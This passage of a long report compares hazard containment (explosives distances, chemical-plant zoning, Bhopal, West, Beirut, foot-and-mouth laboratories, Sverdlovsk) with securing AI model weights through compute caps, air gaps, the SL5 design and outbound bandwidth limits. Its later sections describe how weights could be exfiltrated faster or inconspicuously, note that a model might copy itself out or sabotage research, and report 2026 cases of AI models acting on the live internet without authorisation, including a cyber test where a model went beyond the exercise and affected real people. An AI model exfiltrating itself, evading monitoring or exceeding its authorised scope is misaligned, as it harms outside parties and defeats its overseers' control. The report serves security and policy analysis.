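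For small stores, a fixed minimum distance replaces the formula. Between 451 and 30,000 pounds, the required distance to houses is normally 1,250 feet regardless of weight, because flying fragments are a greater danger than the blast at these weights. Cutting a stock from 30,000 pounds to 1,000 therefore doesn't normally reduce the required distance.

Strengthening an explosives store helps much less than a containment building does at a reactor. For 100,000 pounds of explosives, an earth cover reduces the required distance from 1,857 feet to 1,625 feet at the front and sides, and above 250,000 pounds it makes no difference.

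Dividing the stock works better. If barriers keep one stack from setting off the next, the distance depends only on the stack that needs the most space. A single store of 400,000 pounds needs 3,684 feet, whereas four stores of 100,000 pounds each, separated this way, need 1,857 feet. If the barriers fail, stacks of this size that explode within about a fifth of a second of each other count as one, because their blast waves merge.

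### Zones around chemical plants

A chemical plant may hold dozens of substances. Some burn or explode and others drift downwind as poisonous gas, so one formula cannot cover them all. Britain developed its present system after a 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people on the site and damaged property some distance away, according to *About land use planning* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

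For each major site, HSE calculates the yearly chance that a typical resident at a given spot would receive a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or poison. Such a dose severely distresses everyone exposed, puts some of them in hospital and kills about 1 per cent. HSE then maps an inner, middle and outer zone, which end where this chance falls to 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million respectively. Its advice on a proposed building depends on the zone and on who would use the building.

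| Proposed development | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Houses | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| Primary school or old people's home | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
| Large hospital or football ground | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

The risk figures are chances of receiving a dangerous dose or worse, not of dying. A dangerous dose kills about one in a hundred people who receive it, and heavier doses kill more, so the yearly chance of death at the edge of the inner zone is between 0.1 and 10 in a million.

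HSE bases the zones on the largest quantity the site has permission to hold, even if the tanks are usually half empty, because the operator could fill them at any time. It can also recommend limiting that quantity, for example by asking that a plant receive a chemical by tanker as needed instead of storing it.

HSE can only advise the local planning authority, which makes the decision and may put the need for housing first, although the courts expect it to give HSE's view great weight. The system aims mainly to stop the number of people at risk from growing, and does little for those who already live too close. Development can still encroach gradually, because a developer can split a large scheme into several small applications, each below the size at which the authority must consult HSE.

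The European Union has a similar law, known as Seveso III after the Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It applies to more than 12,000 sites, grouped by how much dangerous material they hold, according to Umweltbundesamt's *The Seveso Directive 2012/18/EU* (2019), a summary from Germany's environment agency. Article 13 of the law, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), requires governments to control where new plants go, how existing plants change, and what anyone builds nearby. Governments must also maintain "appropriate safety distances" between plants and homes over the long term. The article gives no figures, so each country must decide what is appropriate. For existing plants, governments must also consider whether extra technical measures are needed to keep the risk to people from increasing.

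### Bhopal, West and Beirut

In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid that evaporates easily, escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. The gas drifted at night through crowded settlements that began just across the road. It killed several thousand people, though estimates of the total vary widely. The factory had opened on the edge of the city 15 years earlier, and poor families had since settled around it, with no effective rule to keep them out. India had no legal process for vetting the sites of hazardous factories until 1987.

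The accident changed European law. When the European Union (1996) revised its directive on industrial accidents, it cited Bhopal and a disaster in Mexico City as proof that it is dangerous to have homes near hazardous sites. The two accidents had led European governments to ask for planning controls on new plants and on towns growing around existing ones.

The explosion at West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people, followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser warehouse that held 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode when heated or contaminated. At 7:51 in the evening, about 20 minutes after the first reports of smoke, some 30 tons detonated. It killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official inquiry, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). A block of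 flats stood 450 feet away, a nursing home 500 feet and a school 552 feet. Lessons at the school had ended long before the explosion.

The warehouse opened in 1962 among open fields, with one house about 250 feet from its boundary. The town had no zoning rules then, and those it adopted in 1967 did not stop it from growing towards the plant. By 1972 a nursing home and a group of houses stood about 500 feet away, and the school, a park and the flats followed. The warehouse was just outside the city limits, where the town had no authority over it.

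The buildings were closer to the warehouse than the military distance rule would have allowed, though the rule did not apply there. For thirty tons (60,000 pounds) of explosive, the required distance at K = 40 is 1,566 feet. Ammonium nitrate is weaker than military explosive, but even if it had only a third of the force, the required blast distance would be 1,086 feet, about twice the actual distance to the flats, the nursing home and the school.

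Twelve of the dead were emergency responders, most of whom had gone to fight the fire. Rules about where to build houses would not have protected them. A national fire code revised after the accident advises crews to withdraw once such a fire is past its earliest stage. New sites without their own safety analysis should plan to evacuate people within a mile.

A ship brought ammonium nitrate, widely reported as 2,750 tonnes, into Beirut's port in November 2013, and workers unloaded it into a hangar the following October. It stayed there for nearly six years beside flammable or explosive materials, in the middle of a crowded commercial and residential district. When it exploded on 4 August 2020, the blast killed 218 people, wounded 7,000 and damaged more than half the city, according to Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021).

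That account comes from a campaigning organisation, but it draws on more than 100 documents, many of them official letters. A year after the explosion, the Lebanese investigation had not settled who was responsible, and legal immunity shielded several senior politicians.

The failure at Beirut was one of enforcement. The way the ammonium nitrate was stored violated international guidance, and officials received repeated warnings. Lebanese law required the army to approve and inspect material of this strength, but the army command said it had no need for the ammonium nitrate. Human Rights Watch also cites legal experts who believe customs officials could have sold or disposed of the cargo without a court order.

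The American standard would not have allowed 2,750 tonnes in one pile at any distance from homes, because that is about 12 times its limit for a single magazine. If its distance rule were applied anyway, the nearest home would have had to be about 1.7 miles away, or 1.2 miles if the fertiliser had a third of the force of military explosive.

### Controlling the land

At Bhopal and in West, Texas, the open land around the plants belonged to people who had no reason to keep it empty. A separation distance lasts only if somebody has the power to prevent construction within it and keeps using that power for as long as the hazard exists.

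The surest way is to own the land, as the operator of a military base usually does. The Department of Defense generally requires explosives to be as far from the base's boundary as from an inhabited building, as if someone might build a house right outside the fence. It makes exceptions for outside land that people cannot enter, but the armed service concerned must then monitor that land for changes.

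Planning law is cheaper than buying land, but it depends on local politicians who also want houses, jobs and tax revenue. The United States leaves most of these decisions to local governments. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a buffer zone became harder to introduce as West grew. It also found 19 other Texas sites with more than 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. Nearly three years after the explosion, 83 per cent of the 40 Texas facilities storing this fertiliser were still within a quarter of a mile of a home, according to a board finding reported by the Texas Tribune (2016).

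### Storing less

For explosives, adding distance seems to be more effective than reducing the quantity on site, though engineers often recommend reducing the quantity first. Suppose the West warehouse held 60 tons of fertiliser with a third of the force of military explosive. To meet the blast distance at K = 40, the flats would have had to be slightly more than three times as far away. To get the same result by cutting the stock, the owner would have had to remove 27 of every 28 pounds, because the required distance varies with the cube root of the quantity.

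Reducing the quantity shortens the necessary distance more for poisonous gas than for explosives. In the formula that American regulators used for radioactive clouds, tripling the distance dilutes the cloud about fivefold (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2), so cutting the release to a fifth has roughly the same effect. The gas at Bhopal was heavier than air and would not have followed this formula closely, but the comparison shows why the value of a quantity limit depends on how the hazard spreads.

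The formulas don't account for how much easier it can be to reduce the quantity stored than to move the neighbours. By 2013, moving the flats, the nursing home and the school at West would have been expensive, but the company could have ordered smaller deliveries. A smaller stock also protects people who move in later, even if the planning authority fails to control building nearby.

In some cases the safe quantity is close to zero. The Bhopal factory made methyl isocyanate and then used it up in producing the pesticide, so storing it in bulk was convenient but not essential. The cargo in Beirut served no purpose while it sat in the hangar, so removing it would have eliminated the danger with little loss to the port. A fertiliser shop is harder to change because its customers want the dangerous product itself.

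### Whether AI has a quantity to limit

The closest thing to a weight limit in AI is a cap on the computation used to train a model, such as the 10^24 operations in the MAGIC proposal. Inspectors could estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and are in use 40 per cent of the time would reach 10^24 operations in about three days.

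Limiting the number of chips at a site would not be enough. With 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the same training run takes about 29 days but uses as much computation in total. Unlike a small explosives store, which does not become more powerful over time, a small computing centre can produce a stronger model by running for longer. An inspector would therefore have to track the total computation used to train each model, including any done at other sites.

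There is also no established K for AI. Armies can test explosives and measure how much pressure breaks a wall, but nobody has found a comparable relation between training computation and harm. Any cap is a judgement about which models might be dangerous, and it goes out of date as algorithms improve, whereas the energy in a pound of a given explosive stays the same. By ControlAI's figures, the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2 has fallen nearly 600-fold, partly because hardware is cheaper.

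Another possible limit is the number of copies running at once. Each copy needs chips and electricity, so a site with hardware for 100 copies cannot run 10,000. This limits how much work the system can do in a day and may leave its supervisors enough time to check it. Following British practice with chemical tanks, a regulator could judge the site by the largest number of copies its hardware could run, whatever number the operator says it normally uses.

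The limit on copies applies only inside the site. A thief who steals one of a thousand identical copies of a model gets everything that model can do, whereas stealing a thousandth of a fertiliser stock yields only a thousandth of its explosive power.

For the same reason, dividing the stock does not help with AI models. Splitting explosives among four magazines makes the worst explosion smaller, but if four sites hold the same model, a theft from any of them is as serious as if only one site held it.

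Storing less can still reduce the risk if it means keeping fewer dangerous models. A developer can choose not to train a stronger system, or delete every copy of one it no longer needs. Deletion works only while the developer controls every copy.

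## What island laboratories show about hazards that can spread

Dangerous pathogens are the closest industrial comparison to a copied AI model, because a small release can multiply far from the site. An explosion is over in seconds and a radioactive cloud thins as it travels, but one infected animal can release far more virus than it took in.

Foot-and-mouth disease is the most infectious animal disease known, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Kingsbury, 2008), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government. The disease affects cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. About ten inhaled virus particles can infect a cow, and an infected pig breathes out some 400 million a day, in principle enough to infect 40 million cattle. The virus also travels on boots, tyres and hay, and in milk. Infected sheep may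 show no signs for 10 to 14 days, and even then the signs are often too mild for a farmer to notice.

Foot-and-mouth disease is harmless to people, and most adult animals survive it, but infected animals lose weight and give less milk, and other countries stop buying the meat. During Britain's 2001 outbreak, which did not come from a laboratory, the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals. The outbreak cost the public and private sectors together about $15 billion.

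### How a laboratory keeps a virus in

The United States grades laboratories on four biosafety levels, and the top two count as high containment. Fans keep the air pressure inside these laboratories lower than outside, so air leaks inwards. Exhaust air passes through fine filters, staff disinfect liquid waste, and everyone who leaves changes clothes and showers.

In most such laboratories, researchers handle the pathogen inside a ventilated cabinet, and the room around it is a second barrier. Cattle and other large animals don't fit in a cabinet, so they move about loose in a sealed room. The walls then become the first barrier, and the staff inside are in direct contact with the infection. A worker can carry the virus out in the nose or lungs, so staff clear their throats and noses on leaving and usually stay away from livestock for another five to seven days. Kingsbury took this quarantine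 as a tacit admission that the showers are not enough.

A typical standard requires the filters to stop at least 99.97 per cent of particles of the size they catch least well. At that rate, 120,000 of the 400 million particles one pig gives off each day would get through a single filter, and about 36 would get through two in a row. The filters probably perform much better in practice, since an expert told Kingsbury that there was no documented case of the virus spreading through such filters. But the calculation for two filters assumes that both fit properly and that nobody has forgotten to replace one.

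### What an island adds

Kingsbury found that an island helps contain a virus only after it has left the building. If the island has no farms, there are few animals for the virus to infect. Water stops vehicles from carrying contaminated mud to the next village, and staff can check everyone at the dock before they leave. The distance to the nearest herd may also reduce airborne spread.

Germany was early to move research on a contagious disease to an island. In 1898 Friedrich Loeffler and Paul Frosch showed that the cause of foot-and-mouth disease was small enough to pass through a filter. Outbreaks kept occurring around Greifswald, where Loeffler was working, and the authorities eventually asked him to find somewhere else, according to the Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut. He began work on the Baltic island of Riems in October 1910. West Germany later ran its own laboratory on the mainland, but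 after reunification the country closed it and moved all its foot-and-mouth research to Riems. American officials objected in 2008 that Riems was no longer really an island, because a road had connected it to the mainland since 1971. Staff can still control traffic on a guarded road, but water no longer stops a lorry from carrying contaminated mud to the mainland.

The American equivalent was Plum Island, 840 acres of federal land off the tip of Long Island, New York. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) ran an animal disease laboratory there from the 1950s. By law, researchers could use live foot-and-mouth virus only on a coastal island, unless the Secretary of Agriculture decided that work on the mainland was necessary and in the public interest.

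In September 1978, healthy animals in a holding area outside the Plum Island laboratory caught foot-and-mouth disease. Investigators never established how the virus reached them, but suspected faulty air flow near the incinerator, leaks in badly maintained filters and vents, and water seeping past a construction barrier. Animal workers then probably carried the virus to the pens. The investigation found ten shortcomings, including untested filters, too few staff and a badly built temporary barrier. Kingsbury attributed all ten to human error rather than inadequate technology.

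The virus never turned up outside Plum Island, and a search of Long Island found no sick animals. The laboratory's safety committee concluded that its building and its rules on movement had failed, and that only the island location had contained the virus. The international body for animal health still treated the United States as free of the disease, so exports could continue. The body's officials told the GAO that it probably could not do the same after a similar release on the mainland. The GAO had earlier estimated that an export ban could cost $6 billion to $10 billion a year.

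Kingsbury cited two other escapes that islands helped to contain, one from the Danish island of Lindholm in 1968 and one from Riems in the 1970s. Three cases are too few to calculate how often an island helps to contain an escape, but they fit what is known about how the virus spreads.

### Pirbright and Sverdlovsk

In August 2007, cattle on farms near Pirbright, in southern England, caught a strain of foot-and-mouth virus that was not thought to exist in the wild. The Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial, which had neighbouring laboratories at Pirbright, were both using the strain. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) concluded that there was very little doubt that the virus came from one of the two laboratories.

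The virus probably escaped through the drains. Inspectors found no fault in the air pressure or filters that could have caused the outbreak. Merial had recently grown 12,000 litres of the virus, and its chemical treatment probably left some alive in the waste. This waste flowed to a treatment plant shared by the two laboratories through old pipes that counted as part of the containment but leaked. The laboratories and the ministry responsible had discussed replacing the pipes for years without finding the money. Contractors' vehicles may then have picked up contaminated mud and carried it to the first farm. Eight outbreaks followed over two months.

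Spratt could not establish which laboratory was the source, because the outbreak virus differed genetically from Merial's stock at five positions and from the institute's at six. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but could not be certain who was responsible.

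Kingsbury called Pirbright the best evidence for an island location. The site had razor wire and intruder alarms, but these could not stop a contractor's lorry that had permission to drive in and out. On an island, the lorry would probably not have reached a farm. New pipes could also have prevented the outbreak, and would have cost far less than moving the laboratories. The case for an island therefore depends on how likely people are to neglect such repairs.

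On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. Anthrax does not spread from person to person. Workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and not replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

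In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the accident from interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and weather data. They documented 77 patients, 66 of whom died. They could trace the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and 60 of those had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. Livestock died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction on 2 April and rarely did so again that month.

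Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that deaths could have reached the hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. That seems too high, because between 1 and 2 per cent of the workers at a ceramics factory inside the strip fell ill, and even 2 per cent of the whole city would have been 24,000 people.

Distance would have helped at Sverdlovsk, because the spores thinned out as they travelled, like a cloud from a reactor. Open country around the laboratory would have put most of the victims out of reach. Containing foot-and-mouth disease requires distance from livestock rather than from people. Canada studies it in downtown Winnipeg, which has many people but little livestock. Whether a site is isolated therefore depends on what the pathogen needs to spread.

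### The move to Kansas

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over Plum Island in 2003, considered the laboratory close to the end of its life and lacking important capabilities. The United States had nowhere to study large animals at the highest biosafety level, which is required for diseases such as Nipah virus that can also infect people. A presidential directive in 2004 called for modern laboratories. DHS's *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* also promised closer cooperation with private companies and a quicker route to market for new technology.

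In January 2009, DHS chose a site at Kansas State University in Manhattan, Kansas. DHS counted 542,507 livestock in the surrounding area, the most for any finalist ABC7 New York listed.

DHS based its confidence in a mainland site on a 2002 study for USDA, which concluded that modern technology could contain the risks anywhere. Kingsbury objected in May 2008 that the study had assessed only whether safe work was technically feasible. DHS had never commissioned a study of whether people would actually do the work safely. The 2002 study did not analyse the 1978 release, and its report omitted the dissent of at least one member of the expert panel. The new laboratory's work would also be riskier, because its trials would expose groups of 30 to 45 animals to airborne virus, whereas Plum Island could handle about 16 large animals.

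Supporters of the move pointed out that the government's laboratory in Atlanta safely handles the deadliest human diseases in the middle of a city. Kingsbury answered that staff there work through cabinets, and that those diseases spread much less easily than foot-and-mouth. After another critical GAO report, DHS repeated that the work would be safe in Kansas and refused to reconsider the site, according to dvm360, a veterinary news outlet.

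### Seventy per cent or a tenth of one per cent

Congress withheld the construction money until DHS had assessed the risk at the Kansas site and the National Research Council, a body of independent scientists, had reviewed the assessment. DHS produced two assessments, and their results were very different.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70 per cent | About 0.11 per cent |
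| Event in question | An outbreak caused by a release, through the two likeliest routes | A release, through any of 142 kinds of accident |
| Likeliest cause | Virus carried out on objects or by workers without breathing protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

DHS described its first result as an "extremely low" risk compared with the chance that the disease would arrive from abroad, which it had not calculated. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* used DHS's own estimates to derive a risk of 70 per cent over the laboratory's 50-year lifetime. That is equivalent to about 2.4 per cent a year, which sounds much less alarming. DHS estimated that an outbreak would cause $9 billion to $50 billion in economic damage.

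The Council thought the true risk could be even higher. DHS had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air and puts a heavy load on the filters. It had also ignored the university's veterinary clinics next door, where many sick animals come and go. DHS's outbreak model covered only seven states and assumed officials could find and slaughter 120 to 720 herds a day, which the Council did not believe.

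The 2012 assessment put the yearly risk at about 1 in 46,000, more than a thousand times lower than the 2010 figure implied. The real gap is even wider, because not every release starts an outbreak. In its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the National Research Council considered the building design sound and accepted that a more complete design might explain some of the drop, but it attributed much of the rest to bad assumptions.

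DHS had assumed, with little justification, that in at least one type of accident its workers would make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere. It had also treated failures as independent when one could make another more likely, and had multiplied several optimistic numbers together. If four such numbers are each ten times too low, their product is 10,000 times too low. The Council did find one error in the other direction. DHS had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes by ignoring how strong the building would be.

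Past accidents also make the 2012 figure hard to believe. Kingsbury listed 14 known or suspected releases of foot-and-mouth virus from laboratories between 1960 and 2007. If each laboratory had a 1 in 46,000 chance of a release per year, it would have taken about 13,000 laboratories to produce 14 releases in that time. Many of the laboratories were older, so the Kansas one could well be safer, but it would have to be enormously safer to match the 2012 figure. Plum Island had one known release beyond its laboratory buildings in about half a century. That rate is closer to the 2010 estimate, although a single event is weak evidence.

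Both assessments covered only accidents, not deliberate acts like the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on a scientist at an army laboratory. Spratt thought that a determined worker at Pirbright could have removed a small amount of virus, and that any such laboratory would struggle to prevent this.

### The laboratory in 2026

In 2008 DHS expected the new laboratory to cost $451 million and open in 2014. It cost $1.25 billion and had its opening ceremony in May 2023. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) found in July that the laboratory was still operating only at the two lowest biosafety levels, so it could not do the work it was built for. A contractor had listed 16 faults serious enough to make the laboratory fail a federal inspection, including problems with room seals and air pressure. USDA, which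 had taken over the building in 2024, expected to receive permission in spring 2027 to work at the third level and had no date for the fourth.

USDA stopped research on Plum Island in 2025, before its replacement in Kansas was ready. Boyer's *Animal Disease Lab Move, Federal Crop Insurance Changes* reports that the Kansas laboratory's director expected diagnostic work on the island to finish by the end of September 2026. The Kansas laboratory does not have permission to hold live foot-and-mouth virus, so no one can yet use its record to settle the dispute over the risk estimates.

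### From viruses to copied models

An island protects against foot-and-mouth disease because the virus needs a cow, pig or sheep within reach. A copied model needs only suitable computers, which can be anywhere a network connection or a traveller with a disk can reach. For a model, the equivalent of an island without livestock would be a world where few computers could run it, or where the owners of large computing centres checked what their customers were running. Governments could work towards that by controlling chips. The largest models can run on fewer computers than small ones can, though the number grows as algorithms improve.

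A disease outbreak is also easier to notice and end than the theft of a model. Infected cattle develop blisters within days, and vets can test the surrounding herds, slaughter the infected animals and eventually declare the country disease-free. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing, and no test can show that every stolen copy is gone. The quarantine for laboratory workers is useful because a person carries the virus for only a few days, whereas a file on a disk can stay usable for years.

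The causes of the accidents are more relevant to AI than the geography. At Plum Island and Pirbright, the designers knew how to contain the virus, but people neglected repairs, took down a barrier during building work or let vehicles through without proper checks. Pirbright's drains have a plausible equivalent at an AI site, such as a maintenance connection or a system for exporting test results. Such channels have to carry something out, and each party may assume another has made the contents safe. Merial's director agreed that the company's waste probably contained live virus, but the safety officer at the neighbouring institute apparently did not know this. Companies sharing an AI facility could easily make the same mistake.

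The Kansas estimates are also a reason for caution in putting numbers on the chance of an AI escape. DHS's two estimates for the same planned laboratory differed by a factor of about a thousand, even though scientists had studied the virus for more than a century. An estimate for an AI facility would be based on much less experience.

Supporters of remote AI sites can reply that an imperfect second barrier is still valuable because it gives people time to respond when the first one fails. The 1978 release supports this argument, since the building and the movement rules both failed and the water still gave officials a chance to find the infection before it reached a farm.

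For AI, this argument works when someone has to carry the copy out by hand. Suppose an engineer on an island copies the weights to a disk just after the day's only boat has left. The guards then have a day to discover the theft and search the passengers. If staff review the copying records once a week, they have about a one in seven chance of discovering the theft before the next boat leaves. With hourly reviews, they would catch nearly every theft that showed up in the records. The delay therefore helps little without frequent checks, and a site in a city could create a similar one by holding every storage device at the gate for a day.

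A remote site does not give guards more time to respond if the weights can leave over a network, because the guards then have only until the transfer finishes.

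## Cutting the network connection

A copy of a model can leave over a network without anyone carrying it past a guard. The operator of a site decides which outside computers its machines can reach, which direction data can travel, and how much can pass each second.

### Five ways to connect a site

| Design | Work it allows | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Full internet access | Anything, including serving customers and letting models act on live websites | Weights, messages and actions, as fast as the line permits |
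| Filtered access | Work that relies on approved outside services | Anything that passes through an approved service or a gap in the filter |
| Offline copy of the web | Training and testing models that search and read web pages | Nothing through the copy, though the site may have other links |
| One-way link inwards | Research with a steady supply of fresh data and software updates | Nothing through the link, so people carry results out |
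| Full air gap | Training, testing and research on material that people carry in | What people carry out, and stray radio signals |

A company that sells access to a model over the internet needs the first design or something close to it. Live access is also convenient in training, because a model that will later book travel or repair software for customers can practise on real websites. However, its mistakes then affect those websites.

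With filtered access, a firewall lets traffic through only to approved destinations. There may be more of these than the operator expects. *Air-gapped LLM blueprint* (2026), a practitioner's guide, advises teams to start by listing every outgoing call their AI software makes. The calls may go to a model on another company's servers that grades answers, to a service that monitors prompts, or to a chat channel that alerts staff when a test result gets worse. The guide suggests blocking all outgoing traffic and watching what breaks. For each part that breaks, the operator can approve the connection, build a replacement inside the site, or do without. Each approved connection makes the site depend partly on the security of whoever runs the service at the other end.

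An offline copy of the web is a large collection of pages that the developer stores on its own servers for the model to search and read. The model cannot place an order or send a message because the pages are not connected to live websites. The pages go out of date, but this matters little when a model is learning to find facts, since the practice questions can come from the same collection. A model learning to use live services needs something more, such as imitation websites.

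Training a model on an offline copy of the internet limits what it can reach, but the building may still have other connections. OpenAI moved its frontier training to such a copy in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company cannot yet isolate this work completely because it still needs some outside links to run and monitor its tests.

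A one-way link uses hardware that carries data in a single direction, for example an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Changing software settings cannot reverse it. Ordinary browsing does not work over an inward link, because the browser cannot send its request, so people outside have to choose what to send in. An outward link lets the site publish results, but it could also be used to send out the model's weights. A developer that advertises a "one-way link" should therefore say which direction it runs.

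A model can be trained behind a full air gap, because training needs no internet connection once the data have arrived. But customers cannot use the model online, and someone has to carry in every software update. People have crossed air gaps around industrial and military networks, usually with flash drives or other portable media. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists access to air-gapped networks among the ways an attacker could get in.

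### The SL5 design

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how an AI developer could work behind an air gap. Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest of five levels that RAND proposed in 2024, with protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and a budget of up to $1 billion.

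The document is a preliminary draft dated March 2026. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, although contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. It focuses on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. Some of that hardware is not yet commercially available. For example, current AI chips lack some of the protections against physical attack that the draft calls for.

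The design has two layers. The outer layer is the SL5 network, which has no connection to any external network. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, protected areas for the computers that work directly with the weights. A researcher who wants to try a new training method would go through these steps.

1. The researcher writes the code at a terminal on the SL5 network.
2. The code goes through testing and receives a cryptographic signature, which lets the enclave's computers recognise it as approved.
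3. The enclave runs the code on the weights. Nobody can write or change code interactively there.
4. The results return to the researcher through a link with an outbound bandwidth limit, a cap on how much data can leave per unit of time.

These steps would slow down research, which often involves trying things quickly. Thiergart and colleagues therefore allow less-tested code in the outer layer. When an AI model writes and runs its own experiments, it does so in that layer, on confined machines with few privileges, while its weights stay in the enclave.

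Outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for material that could corrupt a model or trick it into misbehaving, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing method reliably detects such material from a sophisticated attacker. Because a developer has to keep importing training data, an air gap is less effective at blocking harmful data than at preventing the weights from leaving.

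### Linked sites and city offices

Under the draft, the SL5 network can cover several data centres and offices, for example an office in San Francisco. The air gap surrounds the whole network, so encrypted lines can run between the sites as long as none connects to an outside system. At each end, the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product would not by itself expose the traffic.

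The San Francisco office would have to follow rules based on those for rooms in which US officials handle secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, radio shielding, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff could not bring in wireless devices, and the draft also strictly limits who may enter. Land around a building gives the operator room for fences and controlled areas, but a developer can meet the network rules in the middle of a city.

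The links are also one of the design's weaker points. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against a determined state, even with two encryption devices. They therefore keep each Weight Enclave in one physical facility and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. If a transfer between enclaves would exceed the bandwidth limit, staff must carry the data on encrypted disks.

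That rule could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites, since the chips in a training run exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which the sites train separately and exchange updates once a day by disk. A single large site would avoid the problem, which gives developers a reason to concentrate their chips, though not necessarily in a remote place.

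The draft has two other important limits. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might try to copy itself out or sabotage research, but they include no measures specifically against this and rely on defences against spies that also work against a model. The network also cannot serve customers over the internet, since they have in mind a laboratory that gets most of its value from using the model internally to automate research. A developer that also sold the model online would need another copy outside the enclave, without its protection.

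### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The time needed to send out a set of weights is

T = 8 × S ÷ B

where S is the size of the file in bytes, B is the outbound bandwidth in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For one terabyte (10^12 bytes), the results are as follows. The last column assumes six bytes for an average English word and the space after it.

| Outbound bandwidth limit | Time for one terabyte | Words of text per second |
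|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 208 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 21 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.1 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 21,000 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 208 |

The formula does not include the site's location. Weights on a remote island with a 10-gigabit line can be copied out in 13 minutes, while copying the same weights out of a city basement with a 1-megabit limit takes 93 days.

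In the SL5 design, hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an attacker takes over the software or nobody notices the theft. The developer sets the limit based on the size of the model and how long stealing it should take. For example, a limit of about 250 kilobits per second would make stealing a one-terabyte model take a year.

A thief might need less time than the table shows. Storing each weight less precisely can shrink the file to about a quarter of its size and cut the time from 93 days to 23, usually with some loss of quality. If four enclaves hold the same model, each with its own 1-megabit limit, a thief with access to all four could take a different quarter from each and also finish in 23 days. Using both methods, the thief could finish in less than six days. When several enclaves hold the same weights, the developer therefore has to consider their combined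 limit as well as the limit on each.

Monitoring makes the limit more effective. A thief who used the whole megabit would block all normal traffic, and somebody would probably notice. To stay inconspicuous, the thief could use only 1 per cent of it, but the theft would then take about 25 years.

The limit also restricts legitimate use. If each running copy of a model writes 50 words a second, a 1-megabit-per-second link can carry the full output of only about 400 copies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave, or combining many results into one. They also concede that the approach assumes weights far larger than the outputs people need. It would not suit a small model that produces video.

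Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to protect small secrets. A 1,000-word description of a new training method could leave over a 1-megabit-per-second link in about a twentieth of a second. RAND warns that such insights can also leak through conversations or a visible screen, and that stealing them could save a rival years of work. A rival with enough chips could then train a similar model without the original weights.

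The limit also has no effect on data carried out on a disk. A person who takes ten minutes to walk out with one terabyte moves data at an average of 13 gigabits per second, faster than the fastest link in the table.

### The network failures of 2026

In 2026 several AI models acted on the live internet in ways nobody had authorised. Some had been connected deliberately, some by mistake, and others got around the controls.

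In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses against cyberattacks in its released models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those actions needed a live connection, so an air gap would have kept their effects inside the test. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

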